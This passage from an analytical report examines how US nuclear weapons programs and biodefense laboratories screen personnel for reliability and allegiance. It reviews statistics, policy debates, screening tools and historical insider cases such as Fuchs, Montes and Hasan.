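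If he is right, testing both caught drug users and discouraged drug use, because people could expect a urine test to reveal it. This deterrent effect is probably the best evidence that any part of the program works, and it depends on an accurate test for what officials want to prevent.

A large number of removals is easy to misread because it may show that a program catches many unreliable people or that it admits too many in the first place. When Abrams publicized the figure of about 5,000 removals a year, he took it to mean that thousands of people with similar problems were still on duty. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

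The 1,900 removals in 1990 do not show how many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, though Abrams later claimed that there were at least 1,900. If supervisors took a month on average to notice a problem and act, only about 160 of the people removed would have been on duty at once. If they took two years, the number would have been about 3,800. The figures do not show how long it took, and they leave out anyone whose problem nobody noticed. They also include many people who lost certification for negligence or a poor attitude, not all of whom were unstable.

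It is equally unclear how many of the 66,133 would ever have caused harm. A guard who smoked marijuana at a party and a guard who was planning a theft would each count as one removal. A program meant to keep impaired people away from weapons can reasonably remove both, but the total is then not a count of dangerous insiders.

### Certified people who did harm

Some people who passed every check later killed others. Abrams describes four cases connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen were certified. In January 1989, a certified marine shot himself in a guard tower. According to the official accounts, three other men who had been certified killed seven people over the following year. One of them, a technician on the submarine Alaska, murdered an elderly couple in their home. He belonged to the crew that would have fired the submarine's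 24 nuclear missiles if ordered to.

Recent reviews of the men had found nothing that would have cost them their certification. In at least two cases, however, colleagues had seen warning signs. The marine had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Shyam Drizpaul, a submarine technician whom the Navy blamed for three of the killings, drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin. Nobody passed this on to his superiors. (A lawyer for his family disputed the official account and claimed that he was himself a murder victim.)

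As with Ivins, the information existed but did not reach anyone who could act on it. The PRP already required people to report on their peers, so such a rule is not enough by itself. Abrams suggests that friendship, inertia and peer pressure make people less likely to report. A young marine may also hesitate to report a friend if he expects it to end the friend's career.

Reports do not always lead to action either. In one Army missile unit in the early 1980s, congressional investigators identified 23 drug users who held PRP certification. They remained certified because officials lacked hard evidence against them. At another site, a company commander ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program for three months, knowing he was unlikely to get replacements for certified staff.

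None of the Bangor killers attacked a weapon, and Abrams attributes none of the killings to an ideological cause. The closest case to deliberate betrayal is John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who held PRP certification and a high-level clearance while serving on a missile submarine. From 1968 he led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union. He did it for money, so his case is weak evidence about ideology, but it shows that someone could hide spying from the program for a long time if he did his job well.

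### Removals for beliefs

None of the six reasons in Abrams's figures mentions beliefs, and neither do the nine on the form that military services now use for their annual reports to the Pentagon: personal conduct, mental disorders, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and other medical conditions.

The military may have removed people for their beliefs, but officials would have had to record any such case under another heading. A missile officer who came to think nuclear weapons immoral, and said so, could have lost certification for a poor attitude, as could a guard who was bored with his job. The 10,132 removals for attitude may include both kinds of people, and the published totals do not separate them.

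The manual requires loyalty to the United States but gives the certifying official little help in judging it. Its detailed guidance covers nine subjects, from debts to computer misuse, but not allegiance. Officials therefore depend mainly on the security clearance, which has its own guidelines on allegiance. They might also notice signs of an ideological plot indirectly, for example if a person lied on a form or knowingly associated with criminals.

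The requirement for a positive attitude could even favor an ideological insider. It excludes people who admit moral doubts about the work, most of whom are presumably harmless, while a saboteur has good reason to sound enthusiastic.

Other nuclear powers have looked at political beliefs more directly. According to Abrams, Soviet officials chose recruits with "sound" political backgrounds for the missile forces, and an officer had to certify the political reliability of the cadets who would command them. Ethnic Russians were barely half the Soviet population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. China examined recruits' backgrounds and could draw the less technical staff from rural areas, which it considered more politically orthodox.

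These governments partly used ethnicity and birthplace as substitutes for belief, and most of the people they excluded were probably loyal. Neither government published removal figures, so we cannot tell whether they kept out anyone dangerous. Political tests also give ambitious recruits a reason to profess the approved views, which makes real beliefs harder to detect.

Ideologically motivated people did try to interfere with US nuclear weapons. Abrams notes that peace protesters in the United States and Europe tampered with Trident submarines and components of several types of missile. These protesters were outsiders whom no reliability program had screened, so stopping them depended on physical security.

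### What a clean record can prove

The US programs were built mainly to find impairment. The stated aim of the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* is to identify people whose judgment and reliability may suffer because of physical or mental disorders, alcohol or drugs. The military program also looks for misconduct, debt and carelessness. These checks make sense for people who handle nuclear weapons, and they probably also catch some insiders who act from greed or resentment. But they could miss someone who is healthy, sober and solvent and acts out of commitment to a cause.

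No insider has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorization, but this is weak evidence that the programs work, because such an act would be very rare anyway. Suppose that, without screening, one certified person in a million would try it each year. The PRP's yearly totals for 1975 to 1990 add up to about 1.65 million person-years, so one or two attempts would be expected, with about a one in five chance of none. The true rate could be much lower, and then a clean record would be likely with or without screening.

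Other safeguards could also explain it. In Abrams's account, firing a land-based missile took four officers in two separate control centers, even after they had received the authorization code, so a disloyal officer whom the PRP had missed could not have launched one alone.

Abrams reported in 1991 that Britain did not screen its nuclear personnel beyond the normal checks on fitness for military service. British forces had court-martialed a heroin addict who had served on two nuclear submarines. Yet Britain, like the United States, had no unauthorized nuclear explosion. This shows that a country could avoid one for decades without American-style screening, but not that the screening was useless, because Britain's nuclear force was much smaller.

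A direct test of the program would be more informative. The military could follow people it turned away and compare them with similar people it accepted, or check how often warning signs known to colleagues reach the certifying official. When Abrams looked for independent evaluations in 1986, he found none, and he could not tell whether the military had ever done its own.

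## How biodefense laboratories have screened staff since 2001

When US officials tightened the screening of biologists after the anthrax letters, they had little more evidence than managers of the nuclear programs had had. The resulting system has two layers. The FBI checks whether the law bars each applicant from access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law regulates. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, must also assess whether each person is suitable.

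### The legal bars of 2001 and 2002

Before 2001, the federal rules on select agents mostly covered shipping. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received the agents, but not if they only stored an agent such as anthrax, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

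The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the anthrax letters, barred a new class of "restricted persons" from access to select agents. The class includes people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, and people in the country unlawfully. It also includes anyone dishonorably discharged from the armed forces and anyone whom the authorities have committed to a mental institution or formally found mentally incompetent or dangerous. Nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are barred too, unless they are permanent residents.

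In 2002 Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which required every laboratory that possesses or uses select agents to register with the government. The Act also added bars on access for anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a group that engages in terrorism or other deliberate violence, or being an agent of a foreign power. The FBI applies all these bars through a security risk assessment of each person who needs access.

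The 2002 bars come closest to addressing ideology, but they concern what people do and whom they associate with. They don't cover someone who privately thinks a mass killing would be justified but has joined no violent group. NSABB also found that the bar on suspected terrorists covered crimes that crossed national boundaries but not domestic terrorism. The bars already excluded members of violent domestic groups, so this gap mattered mainly for people acting alone. The bar on nationals of certain countries, by contrast, is too broad, because it excludes people who have done nothing suspicious, much as the Soviet preference for ethnic Russians did in nuclear posts.

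The government could not check everyone at once, so in November 2003 the two agencies in charge, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, changed their rules to allow provisional access. According to a notice reprinted by vLex, this gave the Attorney General more time to finish assessing people who had already sent in their information. For a while, some scientists could work with select agents before the FBI had finished checking them.

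### What the FBI check can find

A security risk assessment starts at the laboratory, where a Responsible Official answers to the government for compliance with the rules. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013), the official registered the applicant's name and received an identifying number. The applicant then completed a form, the official reviewed and signed it, and the laboratory mailed it with two sets of fingerprints to an FBI office in West Virginia.

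The form asks about crimes, drug use, mental health history and military discharge. FBI staff search federal databases for a criminal record, possible ties to terrorism and immigration status, and investigate further if necessary. Approval lasted five years in 2009 and now lasts three. While an approval is in effect, the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest and fingerprint the person. By 2009 the FBI was also checking approved people's names against its terrorism watchlist and other databases about every six months.

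*Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (National Research Council, 2009) concluded that the databases the FBI searches when it checks applicants were comparable to those the government uses for security clearances, and perhaps more numerous. The check is therefore a fairly thorough search for existing records, but it does not include a drug test, a credit report or the interviews with acquaintances that a clearance investigation can involve. The FBI relies largely on the applicant's own answer about current drug use.

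The check also leaves out most of a person's psychiatric history. People who voluntarily seek treatment or have voluntarily stayed in a psychiatric hospital remain eligible. Many scientists did not know this, and at public meetings in 2009 some worried that they would be disqualified by treatment for depression or by a discharge under the military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. The National Research Council explained that neither would disqualify someone by itself and asked the government to make the form clearer.

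Bruce Ivins would have passed this check in 2001. He presumably did pass it later, because he was still researching anthrax at the Army institute when the new rules took effect. His involuntary commitment, which met one of the legal criteria for exclusion, came only weeks before his death.

### How many people the FBI check excludes

The check excludes very few people. By the time of the 2009 report, the government had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192, or 0.6 percent. Of those refused, 58 appealed and 22 won. Applicants could appeal only to correct factual errors, so more than one in ten refusals apparently rested on a mistake in the records.

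As of July 2026, the latest annual figures in the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* are for 2024. At the end of that year, 8,902 people had the program's approval to work with select agents. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. During 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four appealed, and none succeeded. There were between 10 and 30 refusals in each of the previous nine years.

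| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Use of illegal drugs | 3 |
| Formal finding of mental incompetence or danger | 1 |
| Under indictment | 1 |

None of the 18 lost access because of ties to terrorism or a foreign power. The FBI refused nobody on those grounds, though people with such ties may have applied.

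NSABB took the low refusal rate as evidence that laboratories were doing "an extremely effective job" of turning away unsuitable people before the FBI saw their names. That may be true, and the prospect of an FBI check may also discourage some people from applying. But the National Research Council pointed out that the rate would also be low if the check were too lax to catch dangerous people. It would be low, too, if hardly any dangerous people applied. The low rate was therefore a weak argument for leaving the system alone.

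### The 2009 debate over a national program

After prosecutors named Ivins in 2008, there were many proposals for identifying dangerous scientists before they could act. A federal working group on biosecurity spent much of its time on the problem. The main question was whether every laboratory with select agents should have to run a formal personnel reliability program like those for nuclear weapons.

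The Army had a Biological Personnel Reliability Program, and the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health had programs of their own. Formal programs of this kind can include the same sorts of checks as the nuclear programs, and sometimes polygraph examinations. Most maximum-containment laboratories, where staff handle viruses such as Ebola, also screened staff beyond the required FBI check. The new Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, for example, was developing a program that combined assessments by its human resources department, employee health service and biosafety officer.

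In May 2009 NSABB advised against a national program "at this time". Its working group had first tried to work out what a good program would look for. It settled on six characteristics:

- no felony convictions
- no ties to terrorism
- no history of scientific or professional misconduct
- emotional stability and sound judgment
- a positive attitude toward safety and security rules
- no vulnerability to coercion

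The group then looked for ways to measure these characteristics and for evidence that they predict who will do harm. It found that some were extremely hard to measure objectively, and it was unclear whether people with all six were any less likely to misuse a pathogen. The group also found no objective way to use assessment results to decide who should have access.

Heavy debt, for example, might make a scientist easier to bribe, but laboratories employ graduate students with large loans alongside well-paid professors, and nobody could say how much debt should count against an applicant. The group also debated psychological testing at length. Tests can often detect a major mental illness, but the group thought that using them to identify a person who intends harm would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

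The board also argued that screening is less useful for pathogens than for nuclear weapons. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist could obtain them without an insider's help. They also multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny sample, which a laboratory may never notice is missing. The argument about natural sources is weaker for smallpox, which survives only in two official repositories, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia. It also doesn't account for how much easier an attack would be for someone who already has a dangerous strain and knows how to grow it. The difficulty of detecting theft by counting samples suggests that laboratories should worry more about who has access.

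The board's last argument was that a burdensome program could harm research. Nuclear weapons scientists had always worked in secret and expected strict security, whereas almost all research on select agents is unclassified and much of it takes place at universities. The board feared that such a program would drive talented young scientists into other fields and move some of the work abroad. The country might then develop fewer vaccines and treatments and be less prepared for an attack or a natural outbreak. Strict rules might also isolate the remaining scientists from their colleagues, which could increase the risk of an insider threat. The board offered no measurements to support these predictions.

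The board also made its recommendation before the Justice Department had published its full case against Ivins, and without being briefed on what the investigation revealed about personnel screening. The strongest argument for stricter checks came two years later, when the panel of psychiatrists that studied Ivins recommended reading people's complete medical records.

The two groups' positions are compatible. The board doubted that testing could reveal a stranger's intentions, and the panel wanted officials to read what doctors had already written about a patient. Neither group knew how many harmless scientists a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also exclude.

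### What the National Research Council recommended

The National Research Council committee also wanted to keep the FBI check rather than replace it with a much stricter one. It considered adding a drug test but found too little evidence that testing would reduce the risk from insiders. The committee thought the government might consider drug tests for people who worked with the most dangerous biological agents, if it ranked the agents by danger. The committee rejected credit checks because there was no clear threshold for refusing someone, and preferred that managers watch for sudden, unexplained wealth among existing staff.

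The committee thought the rules were too harsh in one respect. The legal bars are automatic and permanent, so a conviction counts the same whether it is one year old or forty. Officials deciding on security clearances, by contrast, consider how long ago an offense happened and how the person has behaved since. The committee recommended that appeals against the FBI check take such circumstances into account.

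Its other main proposal was to pay more attention to people after they receive access. The committee cited research on spies, attackers and violent employees, which found that most people who do harm move gradually from an idea to an act and give signals along the way. It argued that trained colleagues and managers could notice many of these signals, so laboratories should teach staff what to look for, make reporting easy and offer help to people in difficulty.

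This research mostly examines people who did harm, looking back for warning signs. It can show that the signs were usually present, but not how often people who never harm anyone show the same signs. Colleagues may therefore report many people who are merely grieving or overworked. Such reports would matter less if they led to help instead of punishment, as the committee intended. NSABB similarly expected most worrying behavior to be temporary and caused by something like a divorce or a death in the family.

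The committee described the airline pilots' union as a model. Pilots can report a colleague who seems unfit to fly to trained union volunteers, who keep no written records and never represent pilots to management but can refer someone to a mental health professional. The committee was unsure how far this would work for security. A scientist who would readily report a tired colleague for safety reasons may hesitate if the report could start a criminal investigation.

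The committee warned that even a good screen could do some harm if managers relied on it too much. It cited industrial psychologists who cautioned that a company that starts giving applicants honesty tests might remove its security cameras, and theft might then rise. A laboratory that trusted its screening completely could likewise pay less attention to what its staff do.

NSABB and the National Research Council both thought the government's rules treated too many pathogens alike, even though some would be far more useful as weapons than others. Both recommended dividing the list of regulated agents by risk, and NSABB proposed shortening it as an alternative. Dividing the list offered a compromise, because officials could demand more of people who worked with the most dangerous agents without burdening everyone else.

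### How Tier 1 laboratories judge their staff

In 2010 President Obama issued Executive Order 13546, which called for security measures that matched the risk of each agent and did as little harm as possible to legitimate research, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. The regulations that followed placed in Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or economic damage. These include the pathogens that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had permission to hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

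A person who wants to work with a Tier 1 agent must pass the FBI check and then a suitability assessment, in which the laboratory itself decides whether to trust them. The regulations require each laboratory to have a procedure for this assessment but leave most of the content to the laboratory. Guidance from the Federal Select Agent Program suggests that, before granting access, the laboratory could confirm where the applicant has lived, studied and worked, check professional licenses and visa status, and obtain local criminal records. These records can reveal arrests and lesser offenses that the FBI check misses because it concerns only serious crimes.

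The guidance also suggests calling references to ask about the applicant's honesty, judgment, emotional stability, vulnerability to coercion and "potential conflicting allegiances". The last of these comes closest to asking about ideology, but the guidance doesn't explain which allegiances should cause concern. For supervisors, the laboratory may also look at complaints against them, how long their staff tend to stay, and what departing staff said about them.

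The laboratory may also interview the applicant, partly to discuss gaps or contradictions in the file. The interviewer can ask about the applicant's views and their attitude toward safety and security rules. An ideological insider could presumably prepare good answers, but would have less control over the references and records.

In adjudication, officials weigh all this information to judge the "whole person". They consider how serious an incident was, how long ago it happened and what the person has done since. Admitting an old offense can count in an applicant's favor, while trying to hide it counts against them. A laboratory can therefore forgive a youthful mistake unless it falls within the legal bars, where the FBI check allows no discretion.

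The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes how up to three officials share the work of screening staff. A Certifying Official confirms that each person meets the laboratory's requirements, and a Reviewer, who may be a lawyer or a security professional, offers a second perspective. Both advise the Responsible Official on whether to grant access. The Certifying Official should ideally come from outside the applicant's chain of supervision. Such an official has less reason to overlook a problem than a military commander who needs the post filled. The arrangement is weaker in small laboratories, where the Responsible Official may also act as the Reviewer if nobody else is available.

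Once a person has access, the laboratory must keep assessing them, partly through self-reporting and peer reporting. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance and health evaluations as well as periodic checks of criminal records and visas. If the laboratory learns that someone has become a restricted person, the Responsible Official must remove their access immediately and tell the program. For less serious concerns, the laboratory can restrict access temporarily or permanently under its own policy.

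Because so much is optional, two laboratories could reach different decisions about the same applicant. Neither drug tests nor credit checks are required, and laboratories do not have to monitor the medical problems or medications of their Tier 1 staff. A laboratory could therefore comply fully without ever reading a therapist's notes, and the failure that the psychiatrists' panel considered most important in Ivins's case could happen again.

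Federal inspectors look for a written description of the program, read any records the laboratory keeps, and interview staff to verify that everyone involved has enrolled and been trained. This can confirm that a program exists, but not that it would find a dangerous person. The annual statistics don't measure this either, because they cover people excluded by the FBI check, not those whom laboratories judge unsuitable.

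### The effects on security and research

No laboratory reported the theft of a select agent in 2024. Nine reported losses. One lost sample was later found, and the other eight reports resulted from record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. These results are reassuring but provide little evidence about how well screening works. NSABB had pointed out that someone could take a trace of a living organism and grow more of it elsewhere without affecting the laboratory's count. As with nuclear weapons, deliberate misuse is also too rare for the absence of reported cases to prove much.

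Evidence of screening's effect on research is also limited. Since 2015, 105 institutions have given up their registration, and the number registered has generally fallen. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which is an ordinary reason for closing a project. But an institution that left because of the burden might give the same reason, since it too would have stopped the work.

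These figures give little support to the board's fear that strict rules would drive the research out of universities. Academic institutions made up 36 percent of registered entities in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program reports that the proportions of each type have stayed about the same since 2015. Universities and colleges have had more approved staff than any other type of institution in each of those years. However, the revised regulations were in place by January 2013, so any scientists or laboratories that left when the rules were new would have done so before these figures begin. The figures also leave out young researchers who chose another field, a group the board was especially worried about.

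Screening is only one burden on these laboratories, which must also secure their buildings, keep detailed inventories, train staff and pass inspections. Of the 15 applications for new registrations that the program considered in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019. Such delays could discourage a university even if all its staff passed the FBI check easily.

Researchers could measure the cost of screening itself by comparing laboratories that run formal reliability programs with similar laboratories that do not. NSABB asked institutions that chose to adopt such programs to track the programs' costs and effectiveness, so that others could judge whether a national program would be worthwhile.

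## What screening tools can and cannot see of a person's beliefs

Screening tools cannot observe beliefs directly, so officials infer them from people's own statements, records, colleagues' observations and computer activity. There is little evidence on how accurate these inferences are. EASI Consult (2009), a firm that reviewed the research behind the US security clearance rules, found almost no studies of security behavior and had to rely on research into similar conduct, such as student cheating and speeding.

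The hardest insider to detect is a calm believer who thinks a cause justifies great harm, has no debts, illness or grudge, and has told hardly anyone about the belief. Several tools could catch such a person after they begin to act, but most would find little evidence before then.

### What people say about themselves

A disclosure form collects what applicants are willing to admit, such as convictions, foreign contacts and membership in violent groups. It is useful mainly because officials can later remove someone for lying on it, even if the fact they hid was harmless. That requires someone to discover the lie, and investigators never followed up on the gaps in Bruce Ivins's forms. Applicants who hold an ideology but have never joined a group or acted on their beliefs can fill out the form truthfully without revealing them.

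In an interview, investigators can ask about gaps in the form and about intentions. EASI Consult's review, which relied on the theory of planned behavior, suggests that intentions matter. In that theory, a person's intention depends on their attitude to an act, what they think others expect of them, and whether they believe they can do it. In one study of students, the intention to be dishonest had a correlation of 0.52 with dishonest behavior, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But an applicant for a sensitive post has far more reason to hide a bad intention than a student in a study.

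Strong principles can also mislead an interviewer. Students who felt morally obliged not to cheat were less likely to intend to cheat, so an employer might reasonably prefer conscientious people. But an ideological insider may feel morally obliged to betray the employer. Ana Montes, a US military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, could have seemed as principled to an interviewer as any loyal colleague. According to Herbig, Montes said at her sentencing that she had felt "morally obligated" to help the island.

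Applicants have less control over what their references say than over their own answers. A former colleague may remember a remark or a friendship that the applicant left out. But references know only what they saw or heard, and an applicant who is cautious about their beliefs will have told them little.

Psychological tests measure personality traits and symptoms of illness. In 2009, the biosecurity board advising the US government thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to use them to identify someone who intends harm. Research on spies gives test designers little help in identifying people motivated by ideology. Herbig describes a psychiatrist who interviewed three men who had spied for money and concluded that their deeper motive was fear of failure. Three interviews cannot show how common that fear is among people who never spy. EASI Consult knew of only one study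 that compared caught spies with similar people who had not spied. It covered drug use, finances, crime, alcohol and emotional problems, but not loyalty or belief.

The polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for reactions that might indicate lying. The National Research Council warned that finding very rare offenders would take an extremely accurate test, which does not exist, and that a polygraph set to catch most spies would flag many more loyal employees than spies. Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. They add that Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, avoided job moves that would have required him to take one.

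Herbig lists suspicious polygraph results among the ways authorities have detected spies. But examiners mostly ask about acts, such as secret contact with a foreign government. A spy has to lie in reply, while a believer who has not yet acted can truthfully say no.

### What records and public posts contain

A records check finds conduct that someone has already documented, such as an arrest, a debt or a dismissal. It is fairly reliable at this, though mistakes in the records have led to some wrongful refusals in the FBI's check on people who work with dangerous pathogens. It is a poor guide to belief because holding a belief usually leaves no official record, so a calm person with a good career would probably pass whatever they believed.

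Public posts are the most direct evidence of belief that an employer can collect without the person's help. They can reveal support for violence or links to a violent group, and they sometimes precede an attack, as they did with Humam al-Balawi, the jihadist writer who blew himself up at a CIA base. They are weaker as predictors of what someone will do. EASI Consult found no study showing how well evidence of disloyalty, including sympathy for people who attack the United States, predicts that someone will later break security rules. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that roughly 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. If that is right, most alarming posts come from people who will not act on their views.

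Screeners who review online posts also find outspoken people more easily than secretive ones. Someone who plans to apply for a sensitive job can stop posting or use another name, which a person with no such plan has no reason to do.

### What colleagues and computers can detect

Colleagues see how a person changes over months or years, which no check before hiring can show. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of cases, supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand.

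That figure probably doesn't apply to calm believers. In the same study, 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute, and well over half of the attackers already had a reputation for being disgruntled. Colleagues can notice an angry person who has just lost a promotion much more easily than a contented employee with a secret conviction.

Some people with extremist beliefs reveal them to co-workers. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to all but their most vital areas. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of the union members reported these remarks. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

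Bunn and Sagan rightly treat Mobley as a missed warning, but they do not report that he harmed any of the plants. His co-workers might have kept quiet because they thought he was only talking, and they may have been right that he would not act against the plants.

Computer monitoring records which files people open, copy and send. It has become more useful as spies have turned to computers. In Herbig's data, electronic files made up 3 percent of the known methods that spies who began before 1980 used to prepare information for transfer, and 28 percent for those who began after 1990. Reliance on memory also rose, from 5 to 14 percent. Montes memorized documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so a system that looked for copied files would have missed what she was doing.

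Employers increasingly want software to interpret such records. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews such systems for nuclear facilities. Some combine background records into a risk score for each person. Others learn normal patterns of movement, network use and communication, and flag departures from them. These systems can run around the clock and connect small signs that no single manager would see together.

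The main difficulty is that systems have very few known insiders to learn from. Developers must therefore judge systems by substitute measures, and Baweja and colleagues caution that good results on these may not carry over to real insiders. They also note that people tend to trust a system's output even when it is wrong, and that many systems cannot explain their results. They recommend using these systems only to support human decisions, since someone can lose their job and reputation over a false alarm.

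Screening tools can detect unusual behavior, but a believer who does the job exactly as expected until the last day shows none. Researchers have also tried using large language models, which can process far more text than any security office and could make it much cheaper to search employees' messages for signs of belief. But such a search would not show which beliefs lead to harm, and software cannot learn that from a handful of cases. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an overview of some 35 years of research, also argues for social science over purely technological approaches.

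### How US clearance rules treat allegiance

Once investigators have collected their information, US officials judge it by the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4. These rules apply to everyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive government post. The first of the 13 guidelines, Guideline A, concerns allegiance to the United States. It concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance" and lists warning signs instead:

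- taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States
- associating or sympathizing with people who commit or attempt such acts
- associating or sympathizing with people or groups that advocate or use violence or other illegal means to overthrow or influence a government, obstruct officials, take revenge on the government, or deny others their rights

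Adjudicators can excuse some of this conduct. They look favorably on a person who did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left after learning of them, or whose involvement was humanitarian and legal. They can also excuse involvement that was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest, or that was so long ago that it casts no doubt on the person today. A student who attended a few meetings of an extremist group to write a thesis could still receive a clearance.

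Belief alone is a weak ground for refusal because every condition on the list involves an unlawful act or someone else's unlawful methods. A person who thinks US foreign policy is immoral but supports only legal ways of changing it meets none of them. Henderson (2019), who writes about security clearances, explains that the guideline concerns unlawful speech or action, and that most problems people would call disloyalty fall under separate guidelines on foreign ties.

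The word "sympathy" makes the rule broader than a ban on acts. Someone can sympathize with a violent group without helping it, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. A cautious official could therefore reject someone over little more than an opinion.

EASI Consult reviewed an earlier version of the guideline, which had almost the same conditions. It thought the government could justify a policy of excluding people who had taken part in attacks on the country, even without evidence about what they would do next. But before giving much weight to association or sympathy, officials would want evidence that these predict a person's own conduct, and EASI Consult found that evidence "largely absent".

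The guideline also fits some causes poorly because it was written to find enemies of the United States. A scientist who belongs to no group but privately thinks a much smaller human population would be better may meet none of its conditions, yet might be far more dangerous than a former member of a banned party.

### Four insiders who acted on belief

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. British security officials had a German consul's report that he was a Communist, but they distrusted it because it came from a Nazi source, and they wanted Fuchs's skills for their wartime atomic project. They cleared him in 1941, and he began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year. When he later joined Los Alamos, the US laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, American officials relied on the British clearance.

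In his case, officials saw a warning sign and accepted the risk. That decision was less foolish than it now looks, because many of the scientists who fled Hitler had left-wing pasts and most of those who did never spied. Rejecting them all would have deprived the project of people it badly needed.

Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 as an 18-year-old physicist from Harvard. That October, while on leave in New York, he offered the Soviet Union information about the bomb. He later said he had feared what might happen if the United States alone had atomic weapons. Investigators could have learned that he had left-wing friends, but many students had such friends when the Soviet Union was an ally. Of the four, he comes closest to an insider who gave no usable sign, and he apparently decided to act only after he had access.

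Nobody at Los Alamos caught Fuchs or Hall. Codebreakers identified them years later by reading Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him.

Montes had agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. When the agency hired her, the visible sign was her open criticism of US policy in Central America as a graduate student, an opinion many Americans shared. She passed a polygraph in 1994. In 1996 a colleague reported specific suspicions about her, and an investigator interviewed her but did not find enough to continue. She kept spying until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

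Nidal Hasan's case is the clearest example of warning signs that people saw but did not act on. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people and wounded 29 at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, he had told colleagues and supervisors for years that suicide bombing was justified, defended Osama bin Laden, and put religious law above the US Constitution. The FBI had also intercepted e-mails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

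An FBI-led counterterrorism team in San Diego found the e-mails and wanted an investigation, but the Washington team had jurisdiction and gave the matter lower priority. Neither team was watching Hasan's later messages, though each believed the other was. In Washington, a junior Defense Department official read Hasan's performance reviews, which were all positive, and decided that the e-mails were part of a research project. Nobody interviewed Hasan, called his colleagues or read his more detailed local file.

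Hasan's statements and e-mails together justified at least a few phone calls, even though it is easy to exaggerate in hindsight how predictable the shooting was. Better follow-up might have stopped Hasan, but it would not have stopped Hall unless someone had first noticed him.

### Why organizations discount warnings

Bunn and Sagan blame the Army's failure partly on its incentives. Removing an officer as unreliable was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of officers with Hasan's specialty. His superiors also knew that he would soon transfer from Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, to Fort Hood, where he would be somebody else's problem. People in the military use the phrase "packaged for export" for the practice of writing good reviews for poor performers so that another command will take them.

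The Army's records made this easier. Each base kept detailed notes on an officer but destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations that went with Hasan to new posts contained mostly yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and some praised his interest in Islamic extremism as research. At least some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look like discrimination. That fear was not unreasonable, but supervisors could have recorded his support for suicide bombing without mentioning his religion.

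Leaders of organizations that think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite praise employees' loyalty to keep morale high, and may come to assume that insider threats exist only elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan also describe a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. Past screening can make both mistakes worse, because managers may treat a background check as proof that a later warning is wrong.

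Frequent false alarms can make security staff careless. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. The protesters were outsiders, but staff who receive dozens of baseless reports about colleagues could also stop checking them carefully.

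Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their cases show how organizations come to ignore warnings but not how often they do. An organization that handles a warning well may prevent the harm, which leaves no famous case to study.

### Motives that form after hiring

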